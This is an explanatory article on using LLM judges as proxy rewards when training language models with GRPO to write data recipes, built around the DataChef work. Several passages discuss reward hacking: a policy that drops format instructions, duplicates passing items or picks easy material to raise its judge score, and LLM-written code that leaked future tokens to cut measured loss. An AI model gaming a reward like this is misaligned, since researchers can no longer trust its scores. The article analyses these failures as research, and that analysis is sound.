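# LLM judges as a substitute for expensive downstream performance in reinforcement learning, and where they mislead

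## Why reinforcement learning sometimes needs a substitute reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. In the research covered here, the policy is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its outputs can be answers to questions, essays or whole computer programs.

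The reward usually takes little compute to calculate. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists its sources: a reward model that has learned from preference data which responses people favour, a fixed rule such as checking a maths answer against the known solution, or an LLM that reads and grades the response. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that a reward model typically needs one pass through a network, and that a rule may need only simple text matching.

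Some tasks have no quick way to check the policy's work. Suppose the policy writes a program that assembles training data for another model. Even if the program runs without errors and the data looks fine, nobody knows how useful the data is until someone trains the other model on it and tests the result. That test score is the true reward, the quantity the researchers want to raise. Because it takes so long to obtain, they train the policy on a proxy reward, a substitute score that is faster to obtain. For example, an LLM acting as a judge can label a sample of the data, with the average label used as the reward. The policy then learns to raise the average label, which may or may not produce a better model.

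### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of the systems in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. GRPO has no fixed standard for a good reward. For each task it samples a group of outputs from the policy, scores every one, and compares each with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

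advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, a group of four outputs with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.187.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

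The update makes the tokens of A more likely and those of C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantage. B's reward equals the mean, so the update makes its tokens neither more nor less likely. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too abruptly. A clipping rule limits how much the algorithm gains from changing a token's probability in one update, and a penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's starting point.

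Only reward differences within the group matter. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every output does no harm. Shrinking the gaps tenfold, to rewards of 0.63, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. As a result, when candidates are nearly equal, differences that are mostly grading noise push the policy as hard as real differences would. Some versions of GRPO, for various reasons, skip dividing by the standard deviation; Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who train LLM agents to carry out machine learning experiments, only subtract the mean. If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though it has used its full generation budget, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement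 Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

GRPO therefore needs many rewards. The original maths experiments sampled 64 outputs for every question. Old rewards are of limited use because the algorithm learns from outputs of the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, and the policy keeps changing. *FlowPipe* (2026), a paper on automatic data preparation, concludes that algorithms of this family are computationally infeasible when each evaluation means training a downstream model.

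### The cost of a true reward

*DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) trained a policy on such a problem. The policy receives a description of a benchmark (a standard test for models) and a list of public datasets. It writes a Python script that selects, filters, rewrites and mixes the raw data into a training set. The script and its training set together form a data recipe. For example, one recipe for a climate science benchmark has an LLM turn open questions from an earth science forum into multiple-choice questions with four options, then searches a general science dataset for entries that mention words such as "climate" or "ocean".

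The true reward of a recipe is the benchmark score of a base model after fine-tuning (further training) on the data. For their final tests, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, making three passes through at most 10,000 examples. One such run is inexpensive, but reinforcement learning would need too many of them.

The project had about 5,000 training tasks and sampled 8 candidate recipes for each, so computing a true reward for every candidate would have required fine-tuning and testing about 40,000 models. Assuming for illustration that each run, including the test, takes one hour on one graphics processor (GPU), the total would be 40,000 GPU-hours. The ten GPUs that the project allocated to reinforcement learning would need 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months.

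Chen and colleagues report far smaller figures. A training step with 128 candidate recipes took 20.2 minutes on average, and the judge model accounted for less than 2 of those minutes. Covering 40,000 recipes takes about 313 such steps, or around 105 hours, a little over four days. The judge ran on two of the ten GPUs, so it used less than 2 GPU-seconds per recipe, compared with 3,600 for the assumed training run.

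Even if each run took fifteen minutes instead of the assumed hour, the fine-tuning alone would still take more than nine times the GPU-hours of the entire reported training. The total may well be higher, because training on the same data can give a somewhat different score each time. Zweiger and colleagues averaged three runs per candidate in one experiment, and doing the same here would triple the total. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, reach a similar order of magnitude for a policy that writes training texts directly, where a separate training run for each reward could in principle require thousands of times more compute than an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for language models.

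Yang and colleagues explain why more hardware helps less than one might hope. A GPU can generate many outputs in one batch, so an extra output requires almost no additional resources. But when running an output means training a model, each candidate needs its own isolated environment, has to load its own data and takes up GPU time, so the resources required grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

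### Projects that paid for the real reward

Some researchers have trained on the real score anyway, and the problem is older than LLMs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had a small network choose the number and size of the filters in each layer of another network, and which layers to connect. They built each proposed network, trained it to classify images, and computed the reward from its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The search covered 12,800 architectures, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), this took two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours. Researchers soon began looking for substitutes. ENAS, a later method, made the reward faster to estimate by letting candidate networks share weights.

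In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to propose improvements to language model training. An automated system turns each proposal into code and runs it. For a task on fine-tuning a maths model, they sampled 256 proposals per group and ran them on 256 GPUs. For a task on training a small language model from scratch, they sampled 128 proposals per group and ran each on 8 GPUs, so one group needed 1,024 GPUs. Each of these runs was limited to 25 minutes. Over the 68 reported training rounds, this adds up to as much as 29,000 GPU-hours for a single prompt.

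Even with a real score as the reward, the average proposal improved but the best proposal in each round did not. By the end, 119 of 128 proposals in the from-scratch task were one of two simple changes that reliably ran and received some reward.

The real reward is practical to compute when each training run is very small. Zweiger and colleagues trained a policy to rewrite a passage into notes, fine-tuned a model on the notes, and rewarded the policy for how well the model then answered questions about the passage. They updated only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and scoring one candidate took 30 to 45 seconds. Training for two rounds, each with 50 passages and 5 candidates per passage, required 500 candidates and raised accuracy from 39.7% with the untrained policy's notes to 47.0%. At the same speed per candidate, scoring 40,000 candidates one after another would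 take between 330 and 500 hours. Zweiger and colleagues list the computation needed for the reward among the limitations of their method.

Another way to avoid the expense is to use fewer rewards. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an LLM agent proposes a way of selecting training data, fine-tunes a model on the selection, checks the score and tries again. It matched expert-designed baselines within a few iterations. Such an agent improves its proposals by reading earlier results, which takes only a handful of training runs, whereas GRPO needs thousands of scored outputs to change the policy's weights.

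### What can take the place of the training run

The obvious way to save compute is to fine-tune a smaller model on less data for less time. The reward still comes from a model that has learned from the data, unlike a score based only on text. But the ranking at small scale has to hold at large scale, and Si and colleagues warn that their own best ideas may not carry over.

A second way to save computation is to use gradients to estimate the influence of each training example. Thrush and colleagues give every example a weight of 1, train a model on the whole set, and calculate how the final metric would change if one example's weight rose slightly. That rate of change is the example's reward, so a single training run yields a reward for every example instead of just one for the dataset. The metric has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which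 a plain count of correct answers does not. The method worked when the training run used Adam, the usual optimiser for LLMs, but failed with a simpler optimiser.

In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related estimate of influence, which compares the direction in which an example would push the model's weights with the direction that would reduce the model's errors on validation questions. They found that synthetic and real examples can have similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, and still differ greatly in influence. A score based only on how the text reads could therefore miss these differences.

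Hand-made statistics use a formula to measure how varied, difficult, or relevant to the task a dataset is, without a downstream training run. They are quick to compute, but a set of wrong answers can be as varied as a set of right ones.

An LLM that labels training examples can catch wrong answers. It checks each example against written criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and suits the task, and the labels combine into a score for the dataset, as in Chen and colleagues' work. The criteria describe properties that good training data should have, but they don't measure what a particular model would learn from the data. Training on flawless examples may not improve a model that can already answer them correctly.

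Finally, an LLM can forecast the score itself. In Yang and colleagues' system, the LLM reads the task and the proposed solution and predicts the result of running it. A forecast is easier to check than an average of labels because it is in the same units as the true reward, while an average label of 0.7 doesn't correspond to a particular benchmark score. Anyone who runs a few candidates can see directly how far off the forecasts were.

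### Goodhart's law

All of these substitutes face the same objection, known as Goodhart's law. Once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it for. For example, exam results reflect learning as long as nobody is working on the results alone. If a school rewards teachers for those results, it may get better teaching at first and then a lot of exam practice.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this can happen to a policy. If output D in the earlier group of four deserves 0.4 but receives 0.7 because it contains something the judge overrates, the mean rises to 0.675. D's advantage goes from −1.07 to +0.17, and that of B, the better output, falls from 0 to −0.51. The policy then produces more outputs like D, which the judge overrates again. An error that affected one candidate in a hundred at the start of training can affect most of them by the end. Random mistakes do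 much less damage, because they favour a different kind of output each time.

Reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a fault in it, can happen with real measurements too. While developing their from-scratch task, Si and colleagues repeatedly saw LLM-written changes that gave the model access to future tokens, which lowers the measured error without improving the model. They had to rewrite the test to prevent this. An LLM judge probably has more such faults than a loss calculation does, and they are harder to list in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) expect reward hacking whenever a search against LLM judges runs long enough, and they re-score what it finds with stronger judges that the search never used.

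The most common check on a proxy is therefore weaker than it looks. Researchers compute the proxy for several existing datasets, train a model on each, and see whether the proxy scores correlate with the models' performance. Chen and colleagues tested their judge this way on 8 to 12 datasets per task, which they sampled from existing sources or selected by response length. No policy had written those datasets to score well with the judge. The check is still worth making, because there is little reason to use a proxy that fails it. But the datasets that matter are the ones a policy writes after thousands of updates toward higher scores, and they may be unlike any in the original comparison.

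A proxy score that tracks performance on existing candidates may stop tracking it once a policy has been trained to raise the score. Testing this directly requires training a policy on the proxy and then carrying out at least a few of the real training runs the proxy was meant to avoid.

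## How a judge model's labels become one reward

Chen and colleagues' judge model, the Data Verifier, is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight LLM from OpenAI, with a fixed prompt. It activates only about 5 billion parameters per token, so it labels text quickly. After the system runs a script that the policy wrote, the judge labels 100 randomly sampled items from the resulting training set, each a question with its answer. For each item, the judge's prompt includes the item and a description of the task, but not the script, the other items or any information about the model that will be trained on the data.

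### From an item to a label

The prompt lists four checks, and the judge works through them in order:

1. **Validity.** The question must be complete and contain enough information to answer it. The answer must be complete and relevant, and must not be a refusal. Text that repeats itself in a loop also fails. An item that fails this check is *invalid* and scores 0.
2. **Format.** If the question asks for a particular output format, such as a single letter, the answer has to follow it. Otherwise the item is a *format error* and scores 0.
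3. **Correctness.** The judge writes its own short reference answer and compares it with the item's answer. If the question has several parts, every part must be right. An item that fails is *incorrect* and scores 0.
4. **Fit to the task.** The item should teach what the task requires. Small deviations are acceptable, such as a brief explanation that the task doesn't forbid. A long essay that never picks an option is a *task mismatch* if the task needs a single letter, and scores 0.4.

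An item that gets through all four checks is a *pass* and scores 1.0. The judge stops at the first failure, so an item that is both wrong and off-topic counts as incorrect and scores 0.

The reward for a recipe r is then:

- R(r) = −λ₁ if the script fails to produce any data
- R(r) = −λ₂ if the data is not in the structure that the training software needs
- R(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) ÷ 100 otherwise, where sᵢ is the score of the i-th sampled item

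The required structure is a list of user and assistant turns. Chen and colleagues specify only that the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, so a broken script always earns less than a working one, even if every item in the working one is wrong.

Suppose the judge passes 62 items, labels 15 as task mismatches and labels 23 as incorrect. The reward is (62 × 1.0 + 15 × 0.4 + 23 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.68. Quite different recipes can earn the same number:

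| Passes | Task mismatches | Incorrect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0 | 32 | 0.68 |
| 62 | 15 | 23 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 50 | 2 | 0.68 |

A person who read the labels would repair these recipes differently. The recipe with 32 wrong answers needs a more reliable source of answers, and the one with 50 mismatches needs different source data or a different question format. But the policy receives only the 0.68, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the script, so a useful filter and a harmful rewriting step in the same script get the same advantage.

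In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to a similar loss of detail when a judge grades a single answer with a yes or no. They use the judge's gradients to estimate how much each token of the answer contributed to the verdict, and divide the reward among the tokens accordingly. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.8 points higher with this method than with a strong baseline that gave one reward per answer. The method would not carry over directly to data recipes. The judge reads only the training items, and running a Python script is not differentiable, so the gradients would reach the words of the items but not the code that produced them.

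### Why 0.4?

Chen and colleagues do not derive the score for a task mismatch from an experiment. Partial credit makes sense because a correct answer to an irrelevant question may do a model little harm, and because partial credit gives the policy something to improve on early in training. But the exact value can determine which of two recipes ranks higher.

For example, compare the recipe with 62 passes and 15 mismatches with another that has 55 passes, 40 mismatches and only 5 wrong answers. If a mismatch is worth m, their rewards are 0.62 + 0.15m and 0.55 + 0.40m, which are equal at m = 0.28. At m = 0.4, the recipe with more mismatches earns the higher reward, 0.71 to 0.68. At m = 0.2, it earns the lower one, 0.63 to 0.65. Fine-tuning a model on each set would show which recipe should get the higher reward, but the answer could well differ from task to task. Irrelevant science questions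 might do little harm to a model preparing for a science test, while essays might teach it to ignore the answer format.

The mismatch label also covers two different faults. Chen and colleagues describe a mismatch as a valid item that is irrelevant to the task, but their prompt also applies the label to conflicts that are likely to make the trained model fail. An essay in place of a letter is such a conflict, and it still earns 0.4. If the question had explicitly asked for a letter, the same essay would be a format error and earn 0. Deleting the format instruction from a script's questions could therefore raise the reward by 0.4 per item without improving the data. Chen and colleagues don't report that their policy did this, but reinforcement learning can find such shortcuts.

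### How much of the reward is luck

Another draw of 100 items from the same training set would give a slightly different average. In the worked example, the standard deviation of a single item's score is

√(0.62 × 1.0² + 0.15 × 0.4² − 0.68²) ≈ 0.43

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, so 0.43 ÷ √100 = 0.043. If the average over the whole set is 0.68, about 95% of 100-item samples will give a reward between 0.60 and 0.76.

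Now take two recipes whose averages over the whole set differ by 0.05. Both rewards are noisy, so the standard error of their difference is √2 × 0.043, or about 0.06. Under the usual normal approximation, the worse recipe gets the higher reward about one time in five. More items make this less likely:

| Items per recipe | Standard error of one reward | Chance of ranking the two recipes wrongly |
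|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.085 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.043 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.021 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.4% |

The extra labelling time would be acceptable. The judge already produces 12,800 labels per training step, or 100 for each of 128 recipes, in under two minutes. Labelling 400 items per recipe at the same speed would take under eight minutes and lengthen a 20-minute step by at most six. But the scripts would also have to produce more items, which takes longer when a script calls an LLM to write each one.

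### What GRPO does with the luck

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make this luck look like a real lead. Suppose all eight recipes for a task are equally good, with an average of 0.68 over the whole set. Sampling noise alone will typically put the highest of the eight rewards at about 0.74 and the lowest at about 0.62. After the division, the luckiest recipe has an advantage of about +1.5, nearly as large as the +1.60 that output A received in the earlier example, where it beat its group's mean by a real 0.3.

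Most groups will contain some real differences between recipes. The next table shows how much of the variance in a group's rewards comes from sampling noise, assuming a standard error of 0.043 for each recipe.

| Standard deviation of the recipes' real averages | Share of variance due to noise |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 42% |
| 0.02 | 82% |
| 0 | 100% |

A sample of 100 items is enough when the recipes in a group differ widely, but when they are similar, most of the update is noise. Versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean would give the luckiest of eight equally good recipes an advantage of just 0.06, compared with 0.3 for a recipe that really leads by 0.3.

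If one of eight recipes has a script that fails and the other seven recipes earn about 0.68, the failed one gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4 each, whatever the size of the penalty. The size does affect the gaps among the seven. With a penalty of 1, a difference of 0.05 in reward between two working recipes becomes a difference of about 0.09 in advantage, compared with about 1.2 in a group whose only spread is sampling noise. So groups with a failure mainly teach the policy to write scripts that run, and data quality has little effect. As failures become rarer and the recipes more alike, the quality score matters more, but so does its noise. Chen and colleagues did see the standard deviation of the rewards fall during training.

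Over many groups, these random errors largely cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward signals, reports that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. The DataChef training had both, since it made a single pass over its tasks and included a KL term.

### Judge error does not average out

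Sampling more items brings the reward closer to the average label that the judge would give to the whole set, but it does not correct the judge's errors. If a judge labels a certain kind of wrong answer as correct, it will do so at the same rate in a sample of 10,000 as in a sample of 100.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with only two labels, pass and fail. Let θ be the share of items that really are good. The judge passes a good item with probability t, its true-positive rate, and a bad item with probability f, its false-positive rate. The pass rate p that one observes is then made up of good items that the judge rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

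p = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ

With t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, a set in which 60% of the items are good has an observed pass rate of 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. If 90% are good, the observed rate is 0.83. The real gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by t − f, here 0.70. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to quality.

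Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (t − f)

For the set with an observed pass rate of 0.62, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60, the correct share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimates t and f from a calibration set (a smaller set of items with known correct labels), and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that t must be larger than f, meaning the judge must do better than guessing.

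*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so t = 0.871 and f = 0.032. If it labelled 10% of all pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. This calculation assumes that both rates are the same across all the pairs, which is fairly reasonable when nobody is rewriting the comments to influence the classifier.

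Dividing by t − f also enlarges the sampling noise, so a standard error of 0.05 becomes 0.07 when J is 0.70 and 0.50 when J is 0.10. The formula is also of little use when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looked for failures in customer transactions handled by LLM agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged no failures. Scaling up a count of zero still gives zero, so without human labels there was no way to tell whether the batch was faultless or full of failures that the judge had missed. The same problem arises when every item in a training set passes.

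### Why a fixed correction changes nothing in GRPO

Correcting every reward in this way before passing it to GRPO doesn't change the advantages, because the correction shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group alike. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point this out for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, and the same algebra holds for averages. For example, rewards of 0.62 and 0.83 give the same advantages as their corrected values of 0.60 and 0.90.

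El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change GRPO's divisor from the standard deviation of the noisy rewards to an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the correction does change the advantages, multiplying each by 1 ÷ J. That factor is about 1.7 for one of their reward models, which wrongly accepted 2% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 39% of good ones. With the correction, a small Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The larger advantages give the reward more weight against the KL penalty. This kind of correction can therefore restore a weakened signal, but it cannot fix a wrong ranking because it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged.

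The rewards can rank candidates in the same group wrongly when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose 65% of recipe A's items are good and 60% of recipe B's, and the judge passes 90% of the good items in both. If it also passes 20% of A's bad items and 29% of B's, the rewards are 0.655 for A and 0.656 for B. The nine-point difference in one error rate is enough to put B slightly ahead, even though A has a real lead of five points. Correcting this would require separate error rates for A and B.

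### Error rates that change with the policy

A judge's error rate can vary widely depending on which model wrote the text. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 LLMs solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the incorrect maths solutions written by a small Llama model and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model's early mistake often leads to a wrong solution that is still consistent and well written.

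DataChef's policy can change the source of the text from one update to the next. One script may keep answers that people wrote on a forum, while another has an LLM write new ones. If training shifts the policy from one kind of script to the other, the judge's false-positive rate may change, even though the judge stays the same.

The next table shows a correction that still uses the original rates, t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, after the false-positive rate has risen to 0.50.

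| Stage of training | Really good items | False-positive rate | Observed pass rate | Corrected with the original rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Later | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The data has become worse by 10 percentage points, but the corrected figure shows an improvement of 11. The correction slightly exaggerates the false improvement because it divides the rise in the pass rate by 0.70.

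*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

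Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, the best method Fiedler tried, starts with an estimate from correct labels on a small sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's labels only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about three times its true size. In reinforcement learning, each of the eight candidate recipes would correspond to one of Fiedler's models and need its own labelled sample.

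Researchers could instead remeasure the error rates periodically during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and at the end. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why the source of the outputs matters: a judge can be excellent at spotting random errors and still miss the ones a particular generator tends to make. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of rates before training, and made half of their calibration answers wrong by changing numbers in correct solutions. A judge may spot these planted errors more easily than a policy's natural ones, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

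Repeated measurement also requires many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 1,500 calibration examples for a single set of maths problems, where the correct answers were already available. Using as many for each of the 25 benchmarks in DataChef's training would take more than 37,000 labels per measurement, and for many of these tasks an expert would have to supply them. Even then, one pair of rates per benchmark would not capture differences between the eight recipes in a group.

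### What an average over items leaves out

So far, the aim has been to recover the true share of good items, but a training set with a higher share is not always better to train on.

A script that produced 100 slightly reworded copies of one correct, relevant question would earn a reward of 1.0, because the judge evaluates each item separately and would pass them all. A script that produced 100 varied questions, ten of them with wrong answers, would earn 0.90, even though a model would almost certainly learn more from the second set. The judge's validity check rejects repetition only within the text of a single item.

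The problem comes from the formula, which scores each item independently. Replacing any item with a copy of one that passed can therefore never lower the average, and deleting items can also raise it. If the script in the worked example kept only the items that passed, its reward would rise from 0.68 to 1.0. The reward would still be 1.0 if it kept only ten of them, because the formula has no term for the size of the set.

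The same problem arises in research on the influence of training examples. The standard method estimates a group's value by adding up the estimated influence of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) argues that this wrongly assumes examples contribute independently. Suppose examples A and B are nearly the same and worth 10 points each, but only 11 together, while C is quite different and worth 6. Choosing the two best individual examples gives A and B, but A and C would be worth 16. The most influential examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing the top-ranked ones produces a redundant set. The paper adds a term for each pair of examples to account for how they affect each other. When used to select instruction data, the extended method consistently beat random selection and had the best overall results on five of seven tasks.

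*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares random selection of fine-tuning data with five methods that select examples by difficulty. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Half of a dataset, even a random half, trained models almost as well as the whole, which suggests that much of the data was redundant. The paper attributes the success of random selection to coverage, since a random sample keeps roughly the variety of the original set, whereas ranking by one property can favor a narrow part of it. The results show that selecting by a sensible score can produce a set no better than a random one. However, the experiments ranked examples by difficulty rather than by a judge's opinion of their correctness, so removing wrong answers could still help.

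People who select data by hand-designed methods usually treat quality and variety as separate goals. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that group similar examples into clusters and choose some from each. LLM judges mostly score single examples, but the survey also mentions work in which an LLM picks the most and least diverse responses from a collection. A reward could combine quality and variety, for instance by multiplying the average label by the share of items that are clearly distinct. The 100 copies would then receive a reward of 0.01 instead of 1.0. However, a policy could learn to raise this reward by disguising its copies as distinct items.

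Coverage can be poor even without duplicates. A climate science test might ask about oceans, ice, clouds and the carbon cycle, but a recipe with 100 different, correct questions about oceans alone would earn full marks because each question suits the task. The set can also be unbalanced. If the correct answer to every multiple-choice item is option A, all the items can pass, but a model may learn to choose A without reading the question.

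A judge could assess the difficulty of a single item, but none of the five labels records it. A hard correct item therefore gets no more reward than an easy one, and in practice it probably gets less. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, make more mistakes as the problems get harder, and then reject correct answers that disagree with their own. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of these experiments, judges rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

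DataChef prompts its judge to write a reference answer, so it is open to the same error. At those rates, a set of entirely correct hard problems would score about 0.51 and a set of entirely correct easy ones about 0.99. Rewarding a policy for a higher average therefore gives it a strong incentive to choose easy material.

Easy material is more useful for training some models than others, but a recipe gets the same average label whether its data is for a model with 1.7 billion parameters or one a hundred times larger. This would be true even if the judge made no mistakes and labelled every item in the set.

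## Training models on data that an LLM has scored

The usual test of a proxy reward compares its scores for existing datasets with the performance of models trained on them.

### DataChef's comparison

Chen and colleagues ran the test on their six evaluation tasks, with 8 to 12 datasets of equal size per task. They measured agreement between the judge's scores and benchmark scores with the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and negative when datasets with higher judge scores tend to produce worse models.

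They tried four other metrics. IFD uses a small LLM to measure how much a question helps predict its answer. DEITA multiplies a complexity score by a quality score, both from models trained for the purpose. The third is a reward model's rating of the responses, and the fourth, VendiScore, measures how varied a dataset's embeddings are.

| Task | Judge | IFD | DEITA | Reward model | VendiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
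| Physics | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 0.59 | −0.48 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.63 | 0.43 | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Climate science (ClimaQA) | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Finance (OpenFinData) | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Chinese idioms (CHID) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

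The judge has the highest mean, but it comes last on climate science, where three of the other methods reach 0.90 or more, and fourth of five on finance. Both the judge and the reward model stay positive on all six tasks. A policy rewarded for IFD on the maths task, or for DEITA on the programming task, might well learn to write worse training data.

At a correlation of 0.59, the judge is useful but still often wrong. If both scores follow a normal distribution, it picks the better of two random datasets about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This falls to 61% at 0.34, the correlation for finance, and rises to 81% at 0.83.

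All of these figures are themselves uncertain because each rests on so few datasets. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is to transform it first:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = 0.63 and n = 9 datasets, z is 0.74 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.06 to 1.54, which corresponds to correlations between −0.06 and 0.91. The next table shows the same calculation for every task. Each row uses the number of datasets that fits the p-values Chen and colleagues report. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero.

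| Task | Datasets | Judge's r | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 9 | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.91 |
| Competition maths | 12 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.87 |
| Programming | 9 | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.91 |
| Climate science | 8 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.29 to 0.90 |
| Finance | 9 | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| Chinese idioms | 9 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.37 to 0.96 |

Only two of the six tasks pass the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. Chen and colleagues use a looser threshold of 0.1, which four tasks pass, and call the signal statistically robust. That claim is too strong for any single task. With 50 datasets, a correlation of 0.63 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.77, narrow enough to tell a good proxy from a mediocre one.

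The six tasks are more convincing together. Treating them as independent estimates of one common correlation gives about 0.61, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.77, so the judge's scores very probably carry some information about which datasets train better models. The same calculation for the reward model gives 0.44, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.66. The intervals overlap so much that the judge's lead could be due to chance.

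Some of the nine datasets are subsets of others, so together they hold less information than nine unrelated datasets would, and the true intervals are probably wider. The benchmark scores are also noisy, which tends to lower the correlation, so the judge's scores may track the real value of the data somewhat better than 0.59 suggests.

### What larger collections show

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a much larger study of existing datasets. The team fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) on more than 120 public datasets, in over 600 training runs, and tested them on 22 benchmarks. The team also gave the datasets many scores, some from LLM judges and some from simple rules, and calculated how well each score predicted the ranking of the trained models.

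The average length of the responses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with performance in maths, but −0.29 in programming. Ratings of the question alone predicted little or correlated negatively with performance. For example, clearer questions tended to go with worse maths results, with a correlation of −0.51. Ratings of the question and answer together, such as correctness and completeness, consistently correlated positively with performance. This supports the design of DataChef's judge, which reads both.

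The length result doesn't show that longer answers cause better performance, because response length may partly indicate when a dataset was made and which model wrote its answers. Maths datasets released in 2023 scored about 35 on average, while those released in the third quarter of 2025 scored about 56. The team attributes this rapid improvement to synthetic step-by-step solutions, which are long.

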